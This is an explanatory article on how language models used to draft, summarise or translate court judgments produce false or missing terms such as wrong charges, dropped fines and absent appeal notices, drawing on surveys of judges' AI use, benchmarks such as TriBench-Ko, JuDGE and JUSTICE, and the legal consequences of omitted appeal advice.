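# Errors in court judgments drafted, summarised or translated by language models

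## What a judgment contains and where language models are used in writing it

A judgment is a court's written decision in a case, with its facts, reasons and orders. Many of the people who act on it were never in the courtroom and rely on the written text. Courts and lawyers now use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to draft, summarise and translate judgments. The results can name the wrong offence, leave out a fine or fail to mention that the defendant can appeal. A busy reader may miss these errors because the text usually reads well.

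### The parts of a judgment

Take an invented case. Jonas Berg paid Marta Lind 8,600 euros for a holiday flat that she did not own. A criminal court convicts her, and its judgment, cut to the bone, looks like this:

| Part | In Lind's judgment | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The prosecution; Marta Lind, defendant; Jonas Berg, claimant | Everyone who has to know whom an order binds |
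| Charge | Fraud | The register of convictions; any court that sentences Lind later |
| Facts | Lind took Berg's money for a flat she did not own | The appeal court |
| Reasons | Why the court believed Berg, and why it chose 14 months | Lind and her lawyer, then the appeal court |
| Operative part | Guilty of fraud; 14 months in prison; a fine of 3,000 euros; confiscation of a laptop; 8,600 euros to Berg; credit for 41 days in custody; Lind pays the costs | The prison, the court registry, Berg |
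| Appeal notice | Lind may appeal to the regional court within ten days | Lind |

The charge is the offence a person is accused or convicted of. The operative part gives the court's orders. Lind's fine and the loss of her laptop are additional penalties, which a court imposes on top of the main one, in her case prison. Real codes require much the same elements. Under Switzerland's *Criminal Procedure Code*, a final judgment needs an introduction that identifies the court and the parties, a statement of grounds, "conclusions" (the operative part) and, if an appeal is possible, instructions on how to bring one.

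The operative part matters more than its length suggests because some of the people who use it need not see the rest of the judgment. Under Germany's *Criminal Procedure Code*, the public prosecution office enforces a sentence from a certified copy of the operative part, which a registry clerk issues with a note that the judgment is enforceable. If the court explained Lind's fine in its reasons but left it out of the operative part, the office's copy would not include the fine. In Switzerland, a trial court that gives its reasons aloud and imposes no more than two years in prison can usually omit the written reasons, unless a party asks for them within ten days or appeals. Lind's 14-month sentence would fall under that limit.

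Other errors can have effects beyond the judgment itself. Swiss authorities pass binding decisions, where necessary, to the offices that carry out sentences and to the register of convictions, so a wrong charge can end up on Lind's record and be seen by the next judge who sentences her. If the judgment omits credit for custody, she could spend an extra 41 days in prison, though the law sometimes grants the credit anyway. In Germany, time on remand after a defendant has waived an appeal, or let the deadline pass, is deducted in full from the prison term.

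A Swiss court must explain or correct the conclusions of its judgment if they are unclear, contradictory or incomplete, or do not fit the grounds. It does so on a party's application or on its own initiative, but someone has to notice the problem first. A reader can see a mismatch between the grounds and the conclusions in the judgment itself. If a model writes both from the same mistaken charge, they will agree, and a reader who has only the judgment will have nothing to compare it with.

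### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the instruction, the judge's notes and the draft so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of existing writing, followed by further training that favours answers which people or automatic checks rated highly.

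This procedure makes text fluent but does not ensure that it is correct. "Lind is guilty of fraud" and "Lind is guilty of embezzlement" are equally fluent, and courts often write both. If the notes mention fraud, the model will usually write "fraud" because the notes make that word more probable, but no separate step compares the finished sentence with the judge's decision unless somebody builds one. Missing terms are even harder to spot. Many real judgments impose no fine, so a sentence that ends after "14 months in prison" looks complete even when a fine has been left out. Newer models can work through a problem at length and reread their sources before they answer, which can catch slips, but the rereading is also generated text and can contain the same kinds of error.

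Many legal products add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages, then gives those passages and the question to the model. *Judging AI* (2025), an article by a US federal judge, compares this to an open-book exam. The search step makes the model less likely to invent material, but it does less to make answers complete, because the model never receives passages that the search misses.

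### Drafting, summarising and translating

Each of these jobs starts from a source text, the document that the output should reflect. The output relates to the source differently in each job.

In drafting, the source text is the judge's decision, a set of notes or the case file, and the output is the judgment. If the notes are much shorter than the judgment, the model has to supply much that nobody wrote down, which may include content the law requires, such as the appeal notice. The input can be very short. In the Taiwanese system that Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* describes, the judge selects settings such as guilty or not guilty and the software writes a complete draft.

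Summarising reduces a finished judgment or a long case file to a page or a paragraph. A summary has to leave things out, so whether a particular omission is an error depends on who will read the summary. Lind's lawyer needs to know about the 41 days, but a law student does not. Almost every reader needs the outcome, meaning whether the court convicted Lind or, on appeal, dismissed her case or sent it back.

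A translation of a judgment should include everything in the original and add nothing. The difficulty is in translating individual terms, because legal systems classify offences, penalties and types of appeal differently, and a word that sounds natural in the second language may have a different legal meaning.

A tool's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another, as a judge's test in *Judging AI* illustrates. After a long trial over a Texas election law, the judge loaded about a thousand documents into Merlin, a platform for searching legal documents. Asked to summarise how curbside voting works, Merlin produced a readable answer within seconds, with links to the testimony. The judge found it a useful introduction to the evidence, though an intern's narrower summary would have been better to paste into an opinion. Merlin did worse when the judge asked it to draft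 a legal opinion on one free-speech challenge to one provision, a claim on which the judge had already published the court's findings and could compare the results. It produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other provisions and parties who were not challenging this one, including some whom the court had already dismissed from the case.

The draft did apply the same legal test as the judge, but the judge suspected that the tool had picked up the plaintiffs' preferred test simply because they had filed more briefs. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it is poor evidence about the error rates of current systems, though the gap between the two jobs is still useful to know about.

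### False statements, missing statements and how to count them

A hallucination is a statement by a model that its source text or the law does not support, such as a conviction for embezzlement in the draft of Lind's judgment. An omission is something the text legally needs but leaves out. If the draft includes Lind's prison sentence and the confiscation of the laptop but not the fine, the judgment is wrong even if every sentence in it is accurate.

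Hallucinations and omissions need different checks. A reader can find a hallucination by checking each statement against the source text. This method cannot find an omission, because there is no statement to check. To find omissions, the reader has to list what the draft should contain, using the judge's decision and the law, before turning to the draft. Some errors are both. A draft that says "embezzlement" instead of "fraud" contains a false charge and omits the true one.

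Researchers usually score the two sides separately. Precision is the share of the items a text contains that are correct. Recall is the share of the required items that the text contains. Lind's judgment needs eight items: the conviction for fraud, the prison term, the fine, the confiscation, the compensation, the credit for custody, the costs and the appeal notice. Suppose a model's draft has six items. Five are right, the sixth is a conviction for embezzlement, and the fine and the appeal notice are absent. Then:

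- precision = 5 correct items ÷ 6 items in the draft ≈ 0.83
- recall = 5 correct items ÷ 8 required items ≈ 0.63
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.71

F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, and it is high only when both are high. It is convenient for ranking systems but can mislead when used to assess a judgment. Deleting the false conviction from the draft raises precision to 1 and leaves recall unchanged, so F1 rises to 0.77, even though the draft now sends a woman to prison without naming any offence. The basic scores also weigh all items equally, so a missing line on costs lowers recall as much as a missing prison term. A court therefore cannot tell from a single F1 figure which of its orders are at risk.

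### How far courts use models for these jobs

The most reliable figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a Sedona Conference Journal article, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from 1,738 serving federal judges, and 112 (22.3%) answered. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna knows of no earlier random-sample study of federal judges' AI use.

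LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%. The figure was 7.3% for summarising text or audio, 1.8% for drafting documents that go on the court file, such as orders, opinions and judgments, and 2.7% for editing such documents.

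Only 110 judges answered that question, so 1.8% is two judges and 7.3% is eight. LawNext gives the survey's overall margin of error as about nine percentage points either way. The categories also cover more than judgments, since a judge who summarises trial transcripts counts under summarising and one who drafts jury instructions counts under drafting.

The true figures may be higher. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although a few questions earlier they had ticked at least one AI tool that they used. Judges may also not know how much their staff use AI. They reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves (39.8% for legal research), but several admitted they were unsure, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to overstate it. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool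 write a memo on a question she had just researched herself. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. About a fifth of judges formally forbid AI use in their chambers, and a third permit it, though some of these explicitly ban using it to write orders or opinions.

Use may also have grown since the survey closed. Three months later, in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly exploring these tools for jury instructions and procedural histories. A procedural history is a standard part of many American opinions.

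There is almost no American evidence on the use of AI for translation. One judge in the survey said staff use it for this. *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (Texas Bar Practice, 2025), which draws on guidelines for judges, lists "unofficial/preliminary" translation of foreign-language documents as an acceptable use. That mostly concerns documents coming into the court and doesn't indicate how many judgments are translated by machine.

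*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares the United States with Brazil and China and finds American courts the most cautious. In China, national and local programmes include software that finds similar cases and generates draft judgments. In Brazil, a very heavy caseload pushes courts towards automation. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Projects can have several purposes; 69 include summarising, and 56 include generating text such as drafts, orders and judgments. Of the 157 projects, 92 are in regular use, and 128 began in 2024 or 2025.

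The Brazilian count of projects cannot be compared with the American survey of judges, because one project may serve a single office or a whole state. Unlike the American survey, the Brazilian count covers whether anyone measures how well the tools work. Courts regularly track performance indicators for 32 of the 157 projects, have no formal indicators for 48, and publish performance reports for 13.

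## Penalties, appeal rights and other terms left out

### Why terms go missing

A model asked to summarise a 40-page judgment in 150 words will usually keep what the defendant did, whether the court convicted her and how long she will spend in prison, because these look central. It is more likely to leave out a fine or an order to return a laptop, which takes up only one line. The human-written summaries that models learn from probably skip orders on costs because these read much the same in every judgment and reveal little about the particular case.

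The important lines in a judgment are also hard to find. Key arguments in long court opinions are few and scattered across thousands of tokens, according to *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026). It cites earlier work suggesting that omitting these arguments could be an even bigger problem than inaccuracy. That research covers a court's arguments, not its orders, but a fine on the third of five defendants is just as easy to miss.

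Language models seem more likely to miss material in the middle of a long document than at the end, where penalties, costs and appeal rights often come. In a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues, described in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), models answered questions about a set of documents most accurately when the relevant passage was at the beginning or the end. *ARC* (2025) found a similar U-shaped pattern when models summarised Canadian court opinions, although the reference summaries of those opinions followed no fixed pattern. Orders on the last page of a judgment are therefore fairly well placed if the model receives only that judgment, but less so if the software pastes it into the middle of a case file. Both findings come from models that are now old, and the bias may be weaker in current ones.

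The end of a document can still be lost simply because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in and produce. Some programs cut off the end of an overlong file, and a draft stops when it reaches the output limit. In both cases, the appeal notice is lost first if it comes at the end, as it does in decisions of Bavaria's administrative courts, for example, according to the Higher Administrative Court of Bavaria's *Seeking legal protection*.

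A model drafting a judgment may leave out an item because it wasn't in the judge's notes. A judge who writes "fraud, 14 months, fine 3,000" is unlikely to add that the defendant has ten days to appeal, because every judge in that court knows it. Instructions against hallucination can make this worse, because a model told to state only what is in the notes would have to omit the appeal notice.

### A summary in which every sentence is true

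Suppose that Lind does appeal, and the regional court's operative part has six terms:

1. The conviction for fraud stands.
2. The prison term falls from 14 months to 10.
3. The fine of 3,000 euros stands.
4. The laptop goes back to Lind.
5. Lind must pay Berg 8,600 euros.
6. Lind pays two-thirds of the costs of the appeal.

A model summarises the judgment like this: "The regional court upheld Marta Lind's conviction for fraud but cut her prison term from 14 months to 10. She must still pay Jonas Berg 8,600 euros and bears two-thirds of the costs of the appeal."

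The summary keeps four terms, and all four are correct:

- precision = 4 correct terms ÷ 4 terms in the summary = 1
- recall = 4 correct terms ÷ 6 required terms ≈ 0.67
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.80

Anyone who checks the summary sentence by sentence will find no errors. But Lind may conclude that she no longer owes the fine, because the summary lists what she "must still" pay and leaves the fine out. She may also never ask for her laptop. A different summary might include all six terms but give the fine as 300 euros. Its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.83, almost the same F1 as before, but anyone who compared the figure with the judgment would find the mistake.

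People without legal training have the most use for such a summary but are badly placed to notice what it leaves out. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people in China who had been through legal proceedings but had no legal education. Half rated their own judgment four or five out of five for difficulty, and 26 had turned to a lawyer or a knowledgeable acquaintance. Thirty-one were willing to use an AI-assisted visual tool for reading judgments. The sample was small and recruited through online posts, so these proportions are rough. Still, a reader who finds the judgment too hard is unlikely to check it for an order missing from the summary.

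### Whether models recognise an incomplete text

The most direct test of omissions in court material is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Seoul National University and the Korean telecoms company KT. It contains 1,414 true-or-false items based on real Korean court decisions. The items cover four tasks a court might give a model: summarising a decision, picking out relevant precedents, identifying the legal issues in a case and matching evidence to claims. Each item targets one of eight risks, including hallucination, omission and bias. The researchers tested 13 models on it.

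To build an omission item, the research team took a correct answer, such as a good summary, and removed one or more legally essential elements. One annotator wrote the items. Three Korean attorneys then independently reviewed every text and label, and the team dropped any item on which the reviewers and the annotator could not agree. The model receives the source text and a prepared statement and must answer yes or no. The correct answer is no when a summary is missing an essential part.

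The models did much worse on these items than on hallucinations:

| Model | F1, hallucination | F1, omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.933 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.889 | 0.470 |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Base (KT) | 0.833 | 0.614 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.71 | 0.450 |

The F1 here differs slightly from the one in Lind's case because it averages separate F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. A coin toss would score roughly 0.5, so the models' average of 0.450 is very poor. That average does include some weak models. A.X-3.1-Light answered yes to every item in the benchmark, so its scores don't measure legal reading, and most of the 13 models are small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

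GPT-5.4 was right on only about 58% of the omission items, after adjustment for the mix of yes and no items. A general habit of agreeing doesn't explain this, because the model answered yes to about half of all the items. Mi:dm's lead is less impressive than it looks, because that model was somewhat more likely than the others to answer no. All the omission scores rest on 180 answers about 36 source items, too few to rank models with similar scores.

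The headline figure also combines different tasks. Omission was hardest in the precedent task, where it means missing a relevant earlier case. Models averaged 33% accuracy there, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%. The results for summaries are more relevant to judgments. Models reached 86.3% accuracy at detecting hallucinations in summaries, but averaged only 60% at detecting when a summary left out something essential. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% in both cases.

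A 2002 Supreme Court decision illustrates both errors. A man with a low IQ had signed a mortgage contract. The court held that the contract was void because he lacked the capacity to make such a decision, rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One false summary reduced the question of capacity to a fixed IQ threshold and described the Supreme Court as agreeing with the lower court. A.X-3.1-Light accepted this summary, but it accepted everything, so we can't tell from this how convincing the summary was.

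The second summary is a better warning because it gives readers the right result and no sign that anything is missing. It reported that the contract was void for lack of capacity, but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it and the point that the man's filing was procedurally valid. A lawyer with a similar client would want to know why the man's appearance in person and his signature did not prove that he understood the contract. Qwen3.5-9B accepted this summary, even though it answered yes only slightly more often than no.

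The wording of the benchmark's questions is a weakness, because the sample prompts in the paper ask whether a statement is "appropriate" or a summary is "accurate", but not whether it is complete. A model could reasonably say yes to a summary that is accurate but incomplete, so the low scores may partly reflect the wording. The models also had at most 64 tokens for an answer, which leaves little room to list what the summary should contain and compare the two.

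The models judged prepared statements and did not write any summaries, so GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.533 does not measure how much it leaves out when it summarises a judgment. The scores are evidence about using a model to check a summary, and they suggest that a court should not rely on asking a model a simple yes-or-no question to find missing terms.

### Model-written rulings in a Polish exam

The best evidence on omissions in text that models wrote themselves comes from the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates have two hours to draft a ruling from a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this task to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. Each model produced a ruling in a single run, with no corrections by the researchers, and the official examining committee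 marked the rulings.

All three models failed, scoring 37, 30 and 8 out of 100 against a pass mark of 50. Most of the lost marks were for legal reasoning, but the committee also found basic formalities missing. Bielik's ruling had no complete header, did not properly identify the parties and lacked the panel's signatures. It also did not address points the case raised, such as the timing of the Chamber's review of the appeal and the payment of the fee. Claude's ruling had no signatures, date or place of issue. GPT-4.1 did better on form. The committee considered its ruling's operative part correctly constructed and properly signed, though the header used informal abbreviations.

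Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A missing signature in a draft does little harm, because a judge has to sign the final ruling anyway. But if the draft does not identify the parties, it may be unclear whom the orders bind. The committee did not dismiss any of the gaps as merely stylistic. The rules required a ruling free of cardinal errors, and all three drafts would have failed on that ground as well.

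The drafts did not look incomplete. At first glance even the committee had the impression of formally correct rulings, and the faults emerged only on closer reading. A model grader missed them too. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct solution, and asked it to mark the same three rulings. One criterion, worth up to 20 marks, was whether all the mandatory parts were present and in order:

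| Model | Form, committee (of 20) | Form, GPT-4o (of 20) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 15 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 18 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 1 | 15 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave its highest mark for form to the ruling without a date, place or signatures.

The models were much more reliable when the researchers asked for formal details one at a time. In a separate test on 101 cases, all three models found the date of the appeal every time and the fee paid in 96% to 98% of cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, because finding a date in a description is easier than drafting a ruling, but the result suggests that a drafting tool should ask for each required item by name.

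The researchers' own software may have contributed to the gaps. The models could search a collection of earlier rulings, from which the team had removed very short segments to get rid of headers, footers and fragments. This could have removed examples of the formalities that the models later left out, although the system also kept the full documents. Karp and colleagues did not test the effect. The exam is also limited as evidence because it had one case and one ruling per model, the models date from 2025, and the examiners knew that the texts were machine-written.

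### No measured rate for missing penalties or appeal notices

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often machine-written judgments lack a penalty or an appeal notice. Several benchmarks score drafted judgments, but none counts these omissions separately.

The largest study, *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 3,462 real Chinese judgments. Each model receives the opening of a judgment, the parties' positions and the facts, and writes the reasons and the operative part. The test omits the closing part, which contains the appeal rights, signatures, date and seal, because the researchers consider it "largely formulaic". It therefore doesn't measure whether a model would leave out the appeal notice.

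The benchmark does score fines, with this formula:

score = 1 − |fine in the draft − real fine| ÷ the larger of the two

If the real fine is 3,000 euros, a draft with 1,500 euros scores 0.5 and a draft with no fine scores 0. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.611, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.574. A model could average 0.574 by including every fine but setting each one about 43% too low, or by getting about 57% of the fines exactly right and omitting the rest. With every case weighted equally, we can conclude only that GPT-5.4 omitted no more than about 43% of the fines.

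The models in this test had to decide the fine themselves from the facts, whereas a judge who uses a drafting tool will normally have decided it already. Even an exact count would therefore not show how often a tool drops a fine that is in the judge's notes, which remains unknown. The benchmark does not score confiscation or loss of rights separately.

Other tests have similar gaps. *JUSTICE* (2026) scores prison terms and fines with the same kind of formula, and the four measures in *JuDGE* (2025) do not include an appeal notice. For *AR-BENCH* (2026), researchers planted errors in judgments by hand. Some of these errors are omissions, in which the defendant is convicted of the main offence and the others are overlooked, but the errors in fines are amounts outside the legal limits rather than missing fines. Automatic graders can also be designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence,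 Not Absence* (2026) describes a grader of clinical notes that was explicitly instructed not to flag them.

Researchers could measure these omissions directly without much difficulty. They could give a model several hundred judicial decisions as lists of orders, have it draft the judgments, and count the missing orders and notices of each type.

### What a missing appeal notice does in law

Leaving out an appeal notice, even a formulaic one, can change how long a case stays open. Under section 58 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (English translation published by juris), the time limit for an appeal starts to run only if the party has received written or electronic information about the available appeal, the court or authority that receives it, where that body is and the deadline. If this information is missing or wrong, the party generally has a year from service, publication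 or pronouncement to appeal.

Suppose a café owner loses a case against an order to close her terrace, and the court serves its judgment on 2 March. With a correct notice of appeal rights, she would normally have a month to seek an appeal. If a model drafted the judgment without the notice and nobody spotted the omission, she has until the following March. For most of that year, the neighbours who complained about the noise cannot be sure that the case is over. A notice with the wrong deadline has the same effect as no notice, so software that only checks for a paragraph on appeals will miss the error.

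The one-year limit does not apply if force majeure prevented the party from appealing in time, or if the party was told in writing that no appeal was possible. A model that adds "this judgment is final" to a judgment open to appeal could therefore keep the case open longer than one that leaves out any mention of appeal.

In American federal criminal cases, Rule 32(j) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which CounselStack reproduces, requires a court that has sentenced a defendant convicted after a not-guilty plea to advise the defendant of the right to appeal the conviction. The rule also covers advice about appealing the sentence. Judges usually give this advice aloud at the hearing, so a written judgment without an appeal notice does not necessarily breach the rule. However, a machine-written script for the hearing that omitted the advice could lead a judge to breach it.

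The Supreme Court considered the consequences of such an omission in *Peguero v. United States* (1999). Manuel Peguero had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, and the trial court failed to tell him that he could appeal his sentence. Nobody disputed that this was an error, but lower courts had disagreed about whether to grant relief to defendants who already knew of their right. The Supreme Court unanimously held that failure to give required advice generally justifies relief after the ordinary appeal process only if it harmed the defendant (FindLaw, 1999). Peguero knew that he could appeal, so he was not entitled to habeas relief, a court order against unlawful detention (Midpage, *Peguero v. United States*).

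Later cases depended on what the defendant knew. In a First Circuit appeal published by Justia, the judges sent Torres-Otero's case back to the trial court to find out whether he had known of his right to appeal despite the missing advice. In OpenJurist's *Fernando Soto v. United States of America*, the Second Circuit held that the omission is subject to harmless-error review, meaning that it does not justify relief if the government proves it made no difference. Under the German rule, the one-year period applies whether or not the party already knew how to appeal.

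## Wrong charges and wrong sentences in drafted judgments

### Errors of decision and errors of copying

Suppose the drafting software writes 41 months in prison instead of 14 in Lind's judgment. If the judge had typed in "14 months", the model made a copying error, perhaps because the notes also mentioned 41 days in custody. If the judge had typed in only the facts and let the model choose the sentence, the model made a decision error.

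In most court tools the judge decides and the model writes up the decision, so courts mainly need to know how often models miscopy the charge or sentence. Most benchmarks instead give the model the facts, let it choose the charge and penalty, and compare its choices with the real judgment. A model that scores badly on these benchmarks could still copy "14 months" correctly every time.

Errors of decision are also harder to identify than copying errors. A copy of Lind's 14-month sentence that gives any other figure is wrong, but another court could lawfully have imposed 12 months or 18. A benchmark that marks 12 months as wrong is partly measuring ordinary differences between judges. Judges have less room to disagree about charges, because the law defines each offence.

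### How JuDGE tests a draft

The Chinese benchmark *JuDGE*, from March 2025, has become a common test for systems that write whole judgments. The model receives the facts section of a real criminal judgment, about 650 Chinese characters on average, and must write the complete judgment, including the reasons, the charge and the penalties.

The researchers took their cases from China Judgments Online, a public database run by the Supreme People's Court. They kept only judgments of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, which excluded the longest and probably the most complicated cases. Law students then checked each judgment's format, reasoning, citations, charge and sentence. Two students read each one, and the team kept it only if both approved. This left 2,505 judgments, 2,004 for training and 501 for testing.

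The facts come from the finished judgment, so a court has already settled them. A judge who starts from contradictory witness statements has a much harder job. The wording of the facts can also reveal the charge. In the benchmark's own example, the charge is fraud, and the facts section describes how the defendant "defrauded" a victim of 81,000 yuan by promising medical help for his father.

To score a draft, software looks for the stock phrases of Chinese judgments and extracts the charges, the prison term, the fine and the cited articles. It records any item it cannot find as empty or zero, so a badly formatted draft also counts as legally wrong.

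Prison terms and fines are each scored with the formula that ChJGBench uses for fines, which divides the gap between the draft's penalty and the real one by the larger of the two and subtracts the result from 1. Lind's real sentence is 14 months, so a draft that gives her 41 months scores 1 − 27 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.34, and a draft that gives her 10 months scores about 0.71. Doubling and halving a penalty get the same score, so 28 months and 7 months both score 0.5, although the first adds 14 months to her sentence and the second removes seven.

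**Charges.** Here the benchmark uses precision, recall and F1. Take a defendant whom the court convicted of theft and fraud, and a draft that names only theft:

- recall = 1 correct charge ÷ 2 real charges = 0.5
- precision = 1 correct charge ÷ 1 charge in the draft = 1
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The draft omits an entire conviction, but errors like this barely lower the average score. The judgments contain 1.26 charges on average, so at most about a quarter of them have more than one. A model that named only one charge per judgment, always a correct one, would still reach a recall of at least 0.87 and an F1 of about 0.93.

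**Cited articles.** The same three measures apply to articles of the Criminal Law.

Two automatic scores compare the wording of the draft's reasons and result with that of the real judgment. METEOR matches words and allows for synonyms, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. Neither score measures legal correctness. Changing "14 months" to "41 months" would hardly affect them, because every other word stays the same.

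### Better wording, similar sentences

Two later systems, *JUSTICE* (February 2026) and Judge-R1, were tested on the same 501 cases. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Judge-R1 in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*. The wording column gives the BERTScore for the section with the court's decision.

| System | Base model | Prison term | Fine | Charges (F1) | Wording |
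|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.666 | 0.508 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Trained on real judgments | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Trained, with legal search | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.680 | 0.551 | 0.961 | 0.889 |
| JUSTICE | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.968 | 0.912 |
| Trained on real judgments | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.667 | 0.544 | 0.942 | 0.889 |
| Judge-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.663 | 0.486 | 0.928 | 0.904 |
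| Judge-R1 | Qwen3-4B | 0.657 | 0.514 | 0.940 | 0.904 |

The rows without a system name come from *JuDGE*. In the first two, training on real judgments made the 7B model's drafts read much more like a court's work and improved the charges and fines, but the prison terms got very slightly worse. A judge who switched to the trained model might trust its drafts more because they read better, although their prison terms would be no more reliable.

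Without training, the model cited only half of the articles it should have (recall 0.50), but 82% of its citations were correct (precision 0.82). With training and search, recall rose to 0.80 and precision fell to 0.75. The researchers attribute part of the drop in precision to the search, which always gave the model ten articles, although the average judgment needs about four.

*JUSTICE* tries to improve the sentence by making the system commit to one before it writes. The system works in three steps:

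1. A search finds ten relevant articles and the most similar past case.
2. A model uses these to fill in a short form with the charge, the articles, the prison term and the fine.
3. A second model writes the judgment from the facts, the form, the past judgment and a template.

In one theft case, a man broke into a home with an accomplice and stole jewellery. The court sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him 2,000 yuan. The older search-based system wrote a judgment with the right crime but ten months and a fine of 3,000 yuan, which scores 0.60 for the prison term and 0.67 for the fine. The form in JUSTICE had seven months and 2,000 yuan, which scores 0.86 and 1.

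Across all the test cases, the gain was smaller. JUSTICE scored 0.709 for prison terms, compared with 0.677 in the researchers' own run of the search-based system. On 500 cases from a different Chinese collection, JUSTICE scored 0.649 for prison terms, 0.498 for fines and 0.898 for charges. So a charge score of 0.97 on familiar data is a poor guide to how the system would do on a new court's cases.

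The form mattered more than the search. When the researchers removed the form and passed the search results straight to the writing model, the prison score fell to 0.553, below the 0.675 the system reached with neither the search nor the form. Prison scores showed the same pattern with both base models and on both collections. The writing model may have copied the prison term from the similar case, whose full judgment was in its instructions.

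Judge-R1 uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good output. For each case the model writes 16 drafts, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

advantage of a draft = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Judge-R1's reward is 60% legal correctness (charges, articles, prison terms and fines), 30% similarity to the real judgment's wording, and 10% "reasoning quality". The software scores reasoning quality only by how long the model's reasoning is and how much it repeats itself, so an argument for the wrong offence can earn full marks on that part. The penalty formula gives 0 ÷ 0 when neither the court nor the draft imposes a fine, a small flaw that Judge-R1 fixes by counting this as a match.

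The 3B model scored 0.663 for prison terms, up from 0.644 with the researchers' own ordinary training, but its score for fines fell from 0.497 to 0.486, even though fines were part of the reward. On Qwen3-4B both scores improved, from 0.622 to 0.657 for prison terms and from 0.444 to 0.514 for fines.

The improvement looks smaller still next to the earlier benchmark results. In the table, the 3B model given ordinary training in 2025 beats the version of Judge-R1 built on the same base model on prison terms, fines and charges, and loses only on wording. The training methods may explain this. The 2025 researchers retrained the whole model, whereas Su and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so their baseline was weaker.

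All these models are small, and most are from 2024 or earlier, but courts may have to use small ones. *JUSTICE* points out that a court would have to process confidential cases offline, which excludes the most powerful models because they mostly run on their makers' servers. Size may not be the main obstacle. In ChJGBench, the far larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.611 for fines, only slightly more than JUSTICE with its 7B model. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different cases, but much of the remaining gap could plausibly come from differences between judges that no model can predict from the facts.

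### Why reasoning models missed the sentence

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025) counted how many sentences models got right, which a closeness score does not show. They gave nine models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked for the charge, the articles of law and the sentence, but not for a full judgment. Several of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

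DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. In 300 cases with one defendant, its F1 for charges was 95%, but it got only 52% of the sentences right. In two sets of 300 cases with several defendants, its F1 for charges was 92% and 85%, and it got 34% and 35% of the sentences right. OpenAI's o1-preview had similar scores for charges but did worse on sentences in all three sets.

The researchers drew 30 of the model's wrong sentences at random from each of the three sets. The sentences were too harsh in 63% of the sample from one set, 60% from another and 47% from the third. That makes about 51 of 90 in total, which is too close to half to show that the model's wrong sentences tend to be too harsh.

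The researchers also read the model's reasoning and describe several causes, though they do not count how often each occurred:

- **Confused crimes.** Some defendants had leased cars, forged IOUs and sold the cars. The model considered fraud and contract fraud, a separate offence in China, and picked contract fraud because there had been a lease. A wrong charge starts the sentence from the wrong range.
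- **Misjudged circumstances.** The model exaggerated some factors that affect a sentence and ignored others.
- **Outdated law.** In a case about running a gambling house, the model based its sentence on an old version of the article.
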